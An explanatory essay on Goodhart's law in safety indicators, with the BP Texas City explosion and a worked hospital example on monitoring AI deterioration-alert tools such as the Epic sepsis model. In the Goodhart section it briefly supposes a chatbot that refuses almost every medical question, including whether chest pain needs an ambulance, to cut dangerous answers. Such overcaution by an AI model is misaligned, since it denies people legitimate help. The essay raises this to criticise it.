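In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical pattern tends to break down when people start using it for control. People usually shorten this to the rule that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. Campbell's law, named after the social scientist Donald Campbell, holds that the more people use a social indicator to make decisions, the more they will corrupt it and the more it will distort the process it was supposed to monitor. For example, when US school districts judged teachers by their students' test scores, some teachers began to teach to the test.

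Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four mechanisms: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

In the regressional mechanism, choosing the option with the best score also selects for luck. Suppose a company tests 20 versions of a chatbot's filter on 200 harmful requests each and releases the one with the best score. Even if every version really blocks 95% of such requests, the best score will average about 97.6%. The company will think it has halved the share of requests that get through, when it has only picked the luckiest version. Testing that version again on new requests would correct the estimate.

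In the extremal mechanism, a relationship that holds in the usual range stops holding outside it. A chatbot that refuses more medical questions gives fewer dangerous answers, and up to a point its users are safer. If the company keeps reducing the number of dangerous answers, the chatbot may end up refusing almost everything, including a question about whether chest pain needs an ambulance. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes this mechanism as harder to anticipate than the regressional one because the behaviour changes sharply.

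Causal failures happen when an organisation changes a measure without changing what made it informative. Suppose teams with complete model documents have fewer incidents, because careful engineers both write documents and prevent incidents. If the company then orders every team to fill in the forms, careless teams will do so without becoming more careful, and the company will no longer be able to tell from the documents which teams are safer.

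In the adversarial mechanism, people respond to an indicator in ways that serve their own goals. If a team has 60 incidents a quarter and gets a bonus for staying below 40, it can record 25 of them as support tickets and report 35. A reward can also increase what it was meant to reduce. Manheim and Garrabrant retell the story, which may not be true, that British officials in India paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the money. An AI company that paid staff for each reported near miss might likewise receive hundreds of trivial reports.

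Only the adversarial mechanism requires anyone to game the number, so no longer tying pay to a measure leaves the other three in place. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove that whether optimising a measure is merely useless or harmful depends on how often the measure is very far from the goal. If very large gaps are common enough, the options with the best scores tend to be those with the largest errors. An operator should therefore investigate a record-low incident count as carefully as a high one.

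### What the injury rates hid at Texas City

On March 23, 2005, workers at BP's Texas City refinery restarted a 170-foot tower after maintenance. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007) reports that operators pumped flammable liquid into the tower for more than three hours without draining any. At one point the liquid stood at 158 feet while the control screen showed 7.9 feet, because the level gauge covered only the bottom of the tower. The reading was falling as the tower filled, and a separate high-level alarm failed. The liquid overflowed, formed a vapour cloud and exploded, killing 15 people and injuring 180. All the dead were contractors working in or near temporary trailers that BP had placed close to the unit.

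The refinery's managers and their superiors had judged safety mainly by personal injuries. In July 2004 the site reported its "best ever" recordable injury rate to a senior BP executive. But leaks and other losses of containment rose 52% between 2002 and 2004, from 399 to 607 a year. BP recorded this figure but didn't use it to manage the refinery. Three workers died in accidents at the site in 2004, yet BP increased the site's bonuses. BP executives considered intervening further but decided not to because injury rates had improved.

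On March 15, 2005, the refinery's business plan warned that the site would probably kill someone within 12 to 18 months. Two days later, and six days before the explosion, the head of the refinery told supervisors that safety performance so far that year might be the best ever.

The Baker panel, formally the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), examined safety at all five of BP's US refineries but did not investigate the cause of the explosion. It accepted that BP had greatly reduced personal injuries, but found that this had made the company falsely confident about the risk of fires and explosions. The panel found significant weaknesses in process-safety culture at all five refineries, so the error was not limited to Texas City. The regulator made a similar mistake. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, federal inspectors had concentrated on workplaces with high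 injury rates and paid less attention to rare catastrophes.

Texas City was mainly a failure of construct validity, but people were also hiding problems. The site's business plan listed "not reporting all incidents in fear of consequences" among its main risks. Of eight earlier incidents involving the unit's vent system, three were in no BP database and five were recorded as environmental releases. BP had investigated only two of the eight as safety incidents. Nobody has shown that anyone misfiled these incidents to protect a bonus, but the effect on the safety figures was the same as if someone had.

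Activity records were unreliable too. Before the explosion, staff had ticked off critical steps in the start-up procedure without completing them and marked an outdated version of the procedure as current.

### Do bonuses suppress reporting?

Many injuries go unreported even where nobody's pay depends on injury counts. Cooper cites UK estimates that workers fail to report between 57% and 80% of incidents, and a study in which a quarter of the injuries recorded as less serious were actually major. Managers have some discretion in classifying injuries because the difference between first aid and recordable medical treatment is small.

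The most detailed recent numbers come from a survey of 72 companies by Oguz Erkal and colleagues. Of these companies, 24 tied pay to safety figures, and 21 of those used the recordable injury rate. Some companies described workers who were afraid to report injuries and managers who downgraded cases to keep them out of the count. When one company removed the rate from its bonuses, recorded injuries rose significantly at first.

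The researchers also compared 13 companies that had put less emphasis on the injury rate with 16 that had not, over 2.43 billion hours of work between 2018 and 2024. Some of the 13 had stopped tying pay to the rate. Relative to the other 16, the 13 companies saw recorded injuries rise by 0.35 per 200,000 hours, about 30% above their earlier average of 1.16.

Oguz Erkal and colleagues think this increase reflects fuller reporting, and they may well be right. If workers had been reporting 30% of injuries, a rise to 39% would account for all of it. But injuries could also have become more common, and the researchers make no causal claim. They also found that recorded injuries fell 43% at companies that had adopted a method for spotting hazards, which they interpret as a real improvement. Without a separate check on reporting, it is hard to justify treating the rise as more honest reporting but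 the fall as better safety. The alliance also has a stake in the result, because it has argued against using the injury rate in its own research.

*Workplace Safety and Health* (2012), a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), found little research on whether incentive schemes affect injury reporting. Several experts told GAO that schemes rewarding low injury rates could discourage reporting. However, Verisk's *Implementing the Right Workplace Safety Incentive Program* notes that two of the six studies GAO reviewed had tested for an effect on reporting, and that GAO's report concluded there was no effect.

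The experts' reasoning still helps to identify where the risk is greatest. *Do Safety Incentives Discourage Workers from Reporting Injuries?* (Claims Journal, 2012) reports that they expected under-reporting where injuries are minor or easy to hide, where rewards are large, and where co-workers press each other to keep quiet. AI incidents are often very easy to hide, since a chatbot's harmful answer may be known only to the user and whoever reads the logs, while a broken arm is obvious to everyone on a building site. Bonuses for low incident counts could therefore do more damage at an AI company than in construction, although this is an inference and comparable data on AI operators don't appear to exist.

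### The case for keeping imperfect measures

Operators still have reasons to count incidents. Hallowell and colleagues consider the recordable injury rate too random for most business decisions, but they grant that it is easy to explain and that companies in different industries define it the same way. In the US mine research described earlier, injury counts helped identify the more dangerous sites. Some companies surveyed by the alliance said that linking pay to injuries had brought money for prevention, such as athletic trainers to reduce muscle strains.

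A flawed count can also be evidence against a manager's claim that all is well, as BP's count of leaks was by 2004. The company would have lost nothing by still counting injuries too, provided it had acted on both figures.

### How well the remedies work

An operator can pair a measure with another that gets worse when people improve the first one in the wrong way.

| Target | How to reach it without improving safety | Paired measure that would get worse |
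|---|---|---|
| Fewer incidents | Record them as support tickets | Harmful events found in support tickets |
| Faster repairs | Patch symptoms, or leave hard cases open | Share of faults that return; age of open cases |
| Fewer dangerous answers | Refuse more questions | Share of harmless questions refused |
| Fewer human overrides | Tell staff to step in less often | Share of planted errors that staff catch |

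The pair of measures in the last row would have exposed the weakness in California's disengagement counts, which a company could lower by telling its drivers to wait longer before taking over. Pairing measures makes gaming harder to hide, but it works only if somebody has to respond when the two diverge. At Texas City, injuries and leaks moved in opposite directions for two years, and executives acted on the injury rate.

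Independent audits are good at finding problems, but they too can fail to get them fixed. Consultants surveyed 1,080 Texas City employees in late 2004 and reported in January 2005 that people there had an exceptional fear of a catastrophic accident. The refinery's leaders accepted the findings, but the explosion followed two months later. At the end of 2004, the site had completed only 33% of the actions from its process-safety investigations. New York City's law on hiring tools requires an independent audit but no response to a bad result. On this evidence, audit findings need deadlines for a response and someone with the power to stop the system.

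An audit also has to be able to find incidents that people have hidden. If a team has moved 25 incidents into a set of 5,000 support tickets, a random sample of 200 tickets will contain one of them on average, and often none. The auditor would be more likely to find them by drawing most of the sample from tickets that mention an injury, a complaint or a refund.

Protected reporting means that people who report their own mistakes aren't punished unless they were reckless. The 30% rise in recorded injuries fits the idea that people report more when pressure eases, but it doesn't show whether protection from punishment has the same effect. A written guarantee may not be enough. Texas City's "Just Culture" policy promised to punish deliberate breaches and spare honest mistakes, but at about the same time the head of the refinery announced more use of punishment to create a "culture of discipline".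 Staff also had little reason to report dangerous conditions when earlier reports had led to no repairs. An operator should therefore track how many reports lead to a fix and share the results with the people who made them.

The evidence on removing safety indicators from pay formulas is mixed. Recorded injuries rose at companies that put less emphasis on the injury rate, as would be expected if reporting became more honest. But after the Texas City site removed the completion of process-safety actions from its bonus formula in 2003, the share completed fell from 95% in 2002 to 79% in 2004, below the target of 90%. The site's process-safety manager noted that the fall had followed the change. Budget pressure may also have contributed, and some of the actions counted in the earlier 95% may have been done only as a formality.

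These results are compatible because rewards affect the two measures differently. An incident count relies on staff reporting incidents, so a bonus for a low count encourages them to keep quiet. A reward for completed repairs encourages managers to do work they might otherwise postpone, and an auditor can inspect the result. An operator should not tie pay to counts of reported incidents or near misses, but it can reward completed repairs if someone independent confirms that they work. GAO reports that one federal programme, which exempts employers with exemplary safety systems from routine inspections, already bars those employers from rewarding low injury rates.

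### A test for any indicator

Before putting a number on a dashboard, an operator can ask whether and how that number would change if the system became more dangerous and nobody noticed. The answer depends on how the danger arises, for example whether the clinic's software starts to miss more heart attacks or the nurses stop checking its decisions.

| Indicator | The software misses more heart attacks | Nurses stop checking |
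|---|---|---|
| Share of staff trained | No change | No change |
| Time to remediate | No change | No change |
| Reported incidents | No change | Falls |
| Override rate | No change | Falls |
| Planted errors that nurses catch | No change | Falls |
| Errors in a random audit of final decisions | Rises | Rises |

If the nurses stopped checking, the incident count and the override rate would both seem to improve. The planted errors would reveal that lapse but not a software fault. Only the audit would detect both, and it has to cover enough cases to include some heart attacks. An operator can test this by introducing a fault into a copy of the system and recording which indicators change.

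The level reading at Texas City would have failed this test. In more than three-quarters of the tower's start-ups over the previous five years, the liquid had risen above the gauge's range. Managers could have learned this from the refinery's computer records, but they hadn't reviewed them.

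## Choosing and reading a set of indicators: a worked example

Suppose a hospital uses software to warn nurses when a patient on an ordinary ward is becoming dangerously ill. Every 15 minutes, the tool calculates a risk score from each patient's pulse, blood pressure, oxygen level and laboratory results, and alerts the nurse if the score passes a set threshold. The hospital, the tool and its figures are fictional, but researchers have found many of the problems in this example in the Epic sepsis model, a warning tool that hundreds of US hospitals use.

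### What happened to the Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a severe response to infection that damages organs, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018, Epic Systems, which sells patient-record software, released a model to predict sepsis. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital. Its AUROC was 0.63, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing. The model raised alerts for 18% of patients but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 with sepsis (67%).

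Epic had reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83. *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, from the University of Michigan research institute IHPI, attributes the difference to the choice of ground truth. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset from the clinician's response, such as an order for antibiotics, so a model could score well by predicting sepsis that doctors had already recognised. The fictional hospital avoids most of this problem by defining deterioration as a cardiac arrest, an unplanned move to intensive care or an unexpected death, which staff record whether or not the tool raised an alert.

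In 2022, Epic released a second version that hospitals can retrain on their own records. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using it, though more than 100 healthcare organisations still used the original. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the second version on 227,091 visits at four US health systems. The second version beat the original at every site, with an AUROC between 0.82 and 0.92.

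To compare the sites, the researchers set each one's alert level so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases. The required score ranged from 14 to 37, so a hospital that copied another's alert level could miss many more cases or raise many more false alarms. Only 13% to 26% of flagged visits involved sepsis. The 60% excludes patients who developed sepsis in their first hour and had no blood count, because the model can't score them reliably. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan, so the model caught at most about 42% of all cases there.

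The method of counting also affects the results. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested the second version, without local retraining, at three hospitals around Boston. The AUROC was 0.86, with 6 false alerts per true alert, when they evaluated it once per hospital stay, but 0.62, with 24 false alerts per true alert, when they evaluated its predictions hour by hour, which is closer to what nurses experience.

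The two studies differ on muting, which blocks repeat alerts for some hours. Wong and colleagues recommend it because it greatly reduces the number of alerts. Tuttle and colleagues found that an eight-hour mute lowered the hourly AUROC to 0.53, probably because an early false alert can suppress a later one that matters. A hospital should therefore test a mute setting on its own past records before using it.

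Epic also sells a Deterioration Index, which is closer to the fictional tool. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled outside tests of this and four other Epic models, and found lower and more variable performance than Epic reported.

### From hazards to indicators

The hospital's software already produces far too many numbers to use as a starting point. Kemell, Nurminen and Vakkuri, in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems from the Point of View of AI Ethics*, sort monitoring metrics into seven categories and note that the software engineering literature had already discussed thousands of metrics by 2000. Starting from hazards gives a much shorter list.

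The worst hazard is that a patient deteriorates, the tool gives no alert, and the nurse therefore assumes the patient is fine. The matching safety claim is that the tool warns of most deteriorations at least an hour ahead, and the indicator is the share for which it does. The hospital sets the threshold at 70% because its old method, a score that nurses worked out by hand, caught about that many. If the share falls below 70%, the clinical lead must bring back the manual score until the model passes a new test.

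The hospital repeats these steps for its other hazards and ends up with ten indicators.

| Safety claim | Indicator | Threshold | Owner | Required action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The tool warns of most deteriorations in time | Share caught at least an hour ahead | Below 70% | Clinical lead | Bring back the manual score; retest the model |
| It works about equally well for all groups | Gap in that share between groups | Over 10 points, with a 95% interval that excludes zero | Quality director | Add manual checks at once; find the cause |
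| Alerts are worth answering | Share of flagged patients who deteriorate | Below 15% | Clinical lead | Review the alert level |
| Alerts bring help | Share followed by a bedside check within 30 minutes | Below 90% | Nursing director | Fix staffing or phone routing |
| Nurses use their own judgement | Override rate | Change of over 10 points in either direction | Nursing director | Review 50 alerts; interview staff |
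| Nurses notice patients the tool misses | Share of missed deteriorations for which a nurse had already called a doctor | Below 60% | Nursing director | Add manual checks |
| Scores resemble those in testing | Stability index | Over 0.1 | IT lead | Check the data feed; retest the model |
| Serious faults don't linger | Age of the oldest open serious case | Over 30 days | Chief medical officer | Suspend the affected function or justify its use in writing |
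| The tool rarely contributes to harm | Harmful incidents per 30,000 patient-days | 4 or more | Patient-safety officer | Decide within a day whether to suspend the tool |
| Wards can manage without the tool | Time to switch to manual checks in a drill | Over 15 minutes | IT lead | Fix the procedure; repeat the drill |

The hospital has about 30,000 patient-days a quarter and has averaged one harmful incident a quarter. If that rate stayed the same, the count would reach four in only about 2% of quarters, so the threshold rarely gives a false alarm. Staff still investigate every incident, even when the count is below the threshold.

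Each indicator has one owner, although hospitals often share accountability for AI. In a 2024 survey of US hospitals that used predictive AI, 74% said that several people or committees were accountable for evaluating it (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025, *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*). Sharing the work makes sense because it requires both clinical and technical knowledge, but one person has to be responsible for responding when an indicator crosses its threshold.

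Health Data Management recommends that a hospital decide in advance who can override the tool for one patient, who can suspend it across a unit, and who can bring it back into use. In the fictional hospital, these are the nurse, the ward's senior doctor and the chief medical officer, respectively.

The indicators also need different schedules. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) suggests weekly or monthly reviews, with extra ones after incidents, sudden changes in performance or software updates. The hospital can check overrides weekly because it has about a hundred alerts a week. Comparing groups requires at least three months of data, because a smaller group may have only three or four deteriorations in a week.

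### Numbers the hospital leaves out

Accuracy would be easy to report but would mislead. In the data from Tuttle and colleagues, 3.3% of hospital stays involved sepsis, so a tool that never raised an alert would be 96.7% accurate. The Epic model caught 62% of sepsis cases and correctly raised no alert for 87.6% of the other patients, so it was only about 87% accurate, which is lower than the score for a tool that misses every case.

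The AUROC is more useful for choosing between models, but it doesn't measure what happens at the alert level a hospital uses. The Institute for Healthcare Improvement's *AI Monitoring* describes a model for predicting readmissions that passed the usual AUROC standard although most of the patients it flagged as high-risk were not readmitted. The AUROC can also hide differences between groups. In the Boston study, it was higher for patients under 34 (0.87) than for those over 69 (0.75), yet the model caught 35% of sepsis cases in the younger group and 67% in the older one.

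The hospital also leaves out the number of alerts sent, which rises with admissions, and the share of staff trained. Uptime stays on the IT department's dashboard. The tool could run without interruption for a month while sending every alert to a phone that nobody carries. The indicator for bedside checks would reveal this.

### One quarter's figures

At the end of a quarter, the hospital's safety committee receives these results, along with a median time to fix from the IT department.

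| Figure | Result | What it means on its own |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful incidents | 3, up from 1, with equal exposure | Chance could easily explain the rise |
| Stability index | 0.04 | The overall spread of scores has barely changed |
| Deteriorations caught, Black patients | 28 of 46 (61%) | Much lower than for other patients |
| Deteriorations caught, other patients | 242 of 310 (78%) | Above the 70% threshold |
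| Median time to fix | 9 days | Most faults get a quick repair |
| Serious cases open for over 90 days | 2 | Both are far past the 30-day limit |
| Override rate | 12%, down from 41% | Nurses are responding differently, for unknown reasons |

If the true incident rate hadn't changed, a split at least as uneven as three to one, in either direction, would happen 62.5% of the time. The 95% interval for the change runs from a fall of about three quarters to a rise of more than a hundredfold, so the count is almost no evidence about the trend. The count also doesn't show that the tool is safe.

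The gap between the groups, 17 percentage points with a 95% interval of roughly 3 to 32, is much harder to attribute to chance. If the tool worked equally well for both groups, a gap at least this large would appear only about 1.6% of the time. The tool would have warned of about eight more deteriorations among Black patients if it had caught the same share as it did among other patients.

The committee also compares patients by sex, age and language. If the four comparisons are independent, chance alone would produce at least one gap this unlikely about 6% of the time. That is a reason to repeat the test next quarter, but the hospital should add the extra checks now, because they are a small burden compared with a missed cardiac arrest.

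### What the figures mean together

The other figures cast doubt on four claims that a manager could easily use to present this as a good quarter: the tool caught 76% of deteriorations overall, the data look stable, repairs take nine days, and nurses seem to trust the alerts more.

The stability index barely responds to a change in a small group, so it can't rule out a problem for Black patients. It would also stay low if the tool had worked badly for this group from the start, because it only measures change. For this reason, Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* that hospitals should test separately for changes in data and for loss of performance.

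The fall in overrides would be welcome if the alerts had become more reliable, but other records suggest that they haven't. Of the 1,350 patients the tool flagged this quarter, 270 (20%) deteriorated, the same share as in the previous quarter. Nurses overrode the alert, meaning they dismissed it without calling a doctor, for 162 patients. Even if all 162 alerts were false, nurses called a doctor for at least 918 (85%) of the 1,080 patients who didn't deteriorate. At the old override rate, the minimum would have been about 49%.

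Some of those calls may have prevented a deterioration, so useful alerts would have been recorded as false ones. Better alerts and better prevention could even have offset each other and left the share at 20%. But a fall of 29 points in one quarter looks more like a change in how nurses work. They may have stopped judging the alerts for themselves, or the hospital may have started to require a written reason for every dismissal.

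If nurses now rely more on the tool, a missed warning is more dangerous than it was before. The tool gave no timely warning of 39% of deteriorations among Black patients, compared with 22% among others, so nurses who assume that no warning means a patient is stable put Black patients at greater risk. No single figure in the table shows this. The share of missed patients whom nurses noticed themselves would test it directly, but that figure requires a chart review and isn't ready yet.

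For the same reason, the two old cases matter more than the median. If either concerns missed warnings in Black patients, the hospital has known about the problem for three months. The three harmful incidents are too few to establish a trend, but reading them could show whether the tool missed those patients and whether a nurse was relying on it.

### What the hospital should do

The hospital should bring back the manual score at once for every patient, alongside the tool. Switching the tool off would remove warnings like those that came in time for 270 patients this quarter, including 28 Black patients. But the tool catches 61% of deteriorations in Black patients, down from 70% with the manual score. If the two methods missed patients independently, using both would catch about 88%.

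The real figure would probably be lower because both methods use the same oxygen readings. Finger sensors often read too high on darker skin, which could make a sick patient look well to both the tool and the nurse, so doctors should confirm doubtful readings with a blood test. Another possible cause is that Black patients are more often on wards where staff take fewer measurements. The data scientists should therefore compare patients within the same ward before they blame the sensors or retrain the model.

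Within a week, the chief medical officer should decide what to do about the two open cases, and the patient-safety officer should report on the three incidents. The nursing director should ask nurses why they are dismissing fewer alerts. Reviewers should read the charts of all 86 patients whom the tool missed, starting with the 18 Black patients. If nurses had noticed 65% of the patients the tool missed in the previous quarter and 45% in this one, the drop would be strong evidence that they had come to rely on the tool too much.

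The hospital should also send its findings to the vendor, since other customers may have the same gap. Lowering the alert level for everyone would catch more deteriorations but would also add false alerts, and nurses already pass most of them on to doctors. The committee should test that option on past records first. If the next quarter shows the same gap, the probability that chance explains both quarters will be below one in a thousand.

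### What laws and standards require

The hospital could not have taken its list of indicators from any of the main rules. Article 72 of the EU's AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to monitor it under a written plan, and to collect and analyse performance data throughout its life. The article specifies no metric, threshold or schedule. A separate article requires providers to state the system's accuracy in its instructions, but they largely choose the measure.

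Like the duty to report serious incidents, Article 72 seems to have kept its start date of August 2, 2026, but it will have little practical effect until the postponed high-risk rules apply. A tool like this one would normally be high-risk because it is a medical device, so the rules will apply to it from August 2, 2028, although the EU's rules on medical devices already require monitoring after sale. Under Article 26, which the EU has also postponed, a hospital in the EU will have to monitor the tool according to the vendor's instructions. If the hospital has reason to think the tool presents a risk, it will have to suspend it and alert the vendor and the authorities.

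ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for managing AI within an organisation. Clause 9.1 requires the organisation to decide what, how and when to measure, and to analyse and record the results. A hospital could therefore track completed training courses and policy reviews without counting missed patients. An auditor might object, but the clause specifies no number that the auditor could cite.

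NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, published in 2023, is voluntary and more specific about content. It calls for organisations to monitor a system's behaviour in use and to plan for overrides, incident response and shutdown. It recommends safety metrics that reflect reliability, robustness and response times to failures, but it sets no values for them and leaves the tolerable level of risk to the organisation. It also recommends documenting the risks an organisation can't measure. For the fictional hospital, these would include harm that appears only after a patient goes home.

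There are good reasons not to put exact thresholds in law. The Epic model needed very different alert thresholds at four sites to catch the same share of cases, and NIST's report on monitoring, by Rao and colleagues, lists the best monitoring schedule as an open question. A rule could still require operators to set thresholds in advance and act when a result crosses one. IHI recommends a similar minimum for hospitals: a fixed schedule, named metrics, and thresholds that trigger a formal decision on whether to keep using the tool.

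### How many hospitals monitor their tools

In the 2024 survey that Chang and colleagues analysed, 79% of US hospitals using predictive AI said they evaluated or monitored at least some of their models after introducing them, including 58% that did so for all or most. Another 18% answered "don't know", so only about 3% said they did neither. The head of IT usually answered the survey, so another department may have been monitoring the models at some of the "don't know" hospitals.

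*Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) used the same survey but also counted hospitals whose models ran outside their patient-record software. By that count, 53% monitored most or all of their models. About a third didn't consistently do any of three things: check accuracy, check for bias or monitor the models after introducing them.

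These figures probably overstate how much useful monitoring takes place. Only about half of the hospitals responded to the survey, and although both studies weighted the answers to allow for this, hospitals with nothing to report may still have been less likely to reply. The question also covered any kind of evaluation or monitoring after introduction, so one review a year could count the same as weekly checks with thresholds and owners. Vendors often have no plan for monitoring after deployment either. Dolin and colleagues cite a review that found one in only 9% of FDA-registered AI healthcare tools.

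Hospitals are meanwhile adding tools that are harder to monitor. The share with generative AI built into their patient-record software rose from 32% in 2024 to 61% in 2025, according to Everson and colleagues and *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*. Hospitals can compare a warning tool's alerts with later cardiac arrests and transfers to intensive care. When generative AI drafts a patient's notes, there may be no such event to count, so a clinician has to read the draft to find what it omitted.
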